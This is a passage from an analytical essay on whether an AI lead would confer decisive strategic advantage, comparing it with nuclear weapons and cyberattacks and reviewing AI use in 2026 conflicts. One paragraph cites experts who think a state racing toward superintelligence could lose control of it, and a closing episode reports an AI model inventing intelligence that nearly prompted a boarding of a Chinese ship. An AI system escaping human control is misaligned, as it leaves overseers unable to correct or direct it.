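The most important unknown in the comparison is how long a lead in AI would last. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied how Soviet spies undermined the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that key AI ideas would leak at a similar rate even under the security of Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, and that rivals would stay close behind. AI may be easier to steal than the bomb, because a trained model is a set of files that a thief can copy, whereas a country that stole a bomb design still had to produce plutonium.

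Aschenbrenner agrees that theft is a danger. In 2024 he thought American companies were so insecure that China could easily steal their methods or finished systems and then start its own rapid progress. He concluded that the United States should lock down its laboratories, but their poor security also weakens his prediction that a lead of a few years would bring complete dominance. The best reply is that a stolen model needs computing power to run. Delaney notes that China's shortage of chips could leave it behind even with the same models. A lead might also grow if AI systems sped up AI research enough, but nobody has yet seen how fast that research could go with machines doing it at full scale.

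A state that leads in AI might lose control of it. Nuclear warheads have no aims of their own, and every government that has built them has kept control over whether to fire them. Amadori and colleagues describe a second group of experts who agree that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful but think people would lose control of it. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would require extremely rapid progress, which is also when the state building the AI would be most likely to lose control.

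Finally, the first owner of superintelligence would face at least one rival with nuclear weapons. In that respect, it would start from a worse position than the United States did in 1945, when no other country had them.

### Cyber operations as a closer comparison

Cyberattacks resemble AI more than nuclear weapons do. Attackers can steal and disrupt as well as destroy, they can usually hide, and no taboo stops them. If those features were enough to make coercion work, states should already have won many concessions by hacking one another.

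There is little sign that cyberattacks have given any state an outsized advantage. Weisiger writes that they have imposed significant losses and forced targets to spend heavily on defence, but have never disabled a whole society as people once feared. Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine, yet Ukraine has kept functioning and fighting. This judgment is based on damage, not on a count of concessions. Most cyberattacks would not qualify for a list like Sechser's, because the attacker makes no public demand and often denies responsibility. A list based on public reports would also miss demands made in private, so its success rate would need even more caution than the rates for nuclear threats.

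The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium and slowed the programme for a time. But this was sabotage, a form of brute force, and it did not persuade Iran to give up enrichment. In 2025 the United States was still demanding that it do so. Dumbacher also mentions successful attacks on American pipelines and water-treatment plants. These attacks show that such systems are vulnerable, but they do not show that the United States changed its policy in response.

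The secrecy problem applies to cyberattacks too, and their effects are often temporary, which gives a determined government a reason to wait. Fearon suggests that their main effect on war may be to make both sides less confident, since neither can be sure that its own systems will work when needed. He thinks this could make war slightly less likely.

AI might change this record by finding weaknesses faster than defenders can repair them. On June 22, 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence agencies (of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) warned that AI models were only months away from causing devastating damage to companies and governments, according to Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, a Japanese article on the US-China rivalry. On June 30, CIA director John Ratcliffe called the capabilities of the most advanced models "digital nuclear weapons".

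Ratcliffe's phrase fits the scale of the harm he feared better than it fits the politics. The agencies also urged companies to build AI into their own defences, advice that would be of no use with nuclear warheads. Weisiger thinks cutting critical systems off from outside networks would still protect them. Fearon is less sure about the balance, and concedes that a state whose AI could remove every intruder from its own systems while disabling an enemy's command networks might gain a great deal in conventional war, at least briefly. The history of cyberattacks so far does not rule out this kind of subnuclear dominance.

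### AI in the conflicts of 2026

The American war with Iran is the best test so far of AI in a large air campaign. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. They add that putting AI into nuclear operations is a lower priority for the Pentagon, although work on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems continues.

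SOFREP's *Pentagon Bets $15B on Artificial Intelligence to Outthink Adversaries* (2026), an article on a military news site, gives more dramatic figures. It says that Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir, reportedly processed 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and helped American forces launch about 900 missiles in 12 hours. The article is enthusiastic about the technology and does not explain where the numbers came from. Iran's government did not surrender, so even if the figures are right, the AI may have made the strikes faster without making Iran any readier to accept American demands.

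This is weak evidence about superintelligence, because the AI systems in use helped people choose targets and did not invent new weapons. It is better evidence against the idea that speed alone wins concessions. Iran also had no nuclear weapons and faced two opponents with far better technology, which is roughly the situation where subnuclear dominance should appear first.

A second episode shows how AI might start a crisis by mistake. According to Toyo Keizai, CNN reported in September 2026 that American forces had set out that spring to board a Chinese ship in Middle Eastern waters, believing it carried parts for nuclear weapons. Armed troops were already in the air when, minutes before the operation, officials checking the intelligence found that an AI model had invented the claim, apparently by combining secret intercepts with material from the internet. One person involved said the mistake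 could have started a war with China.
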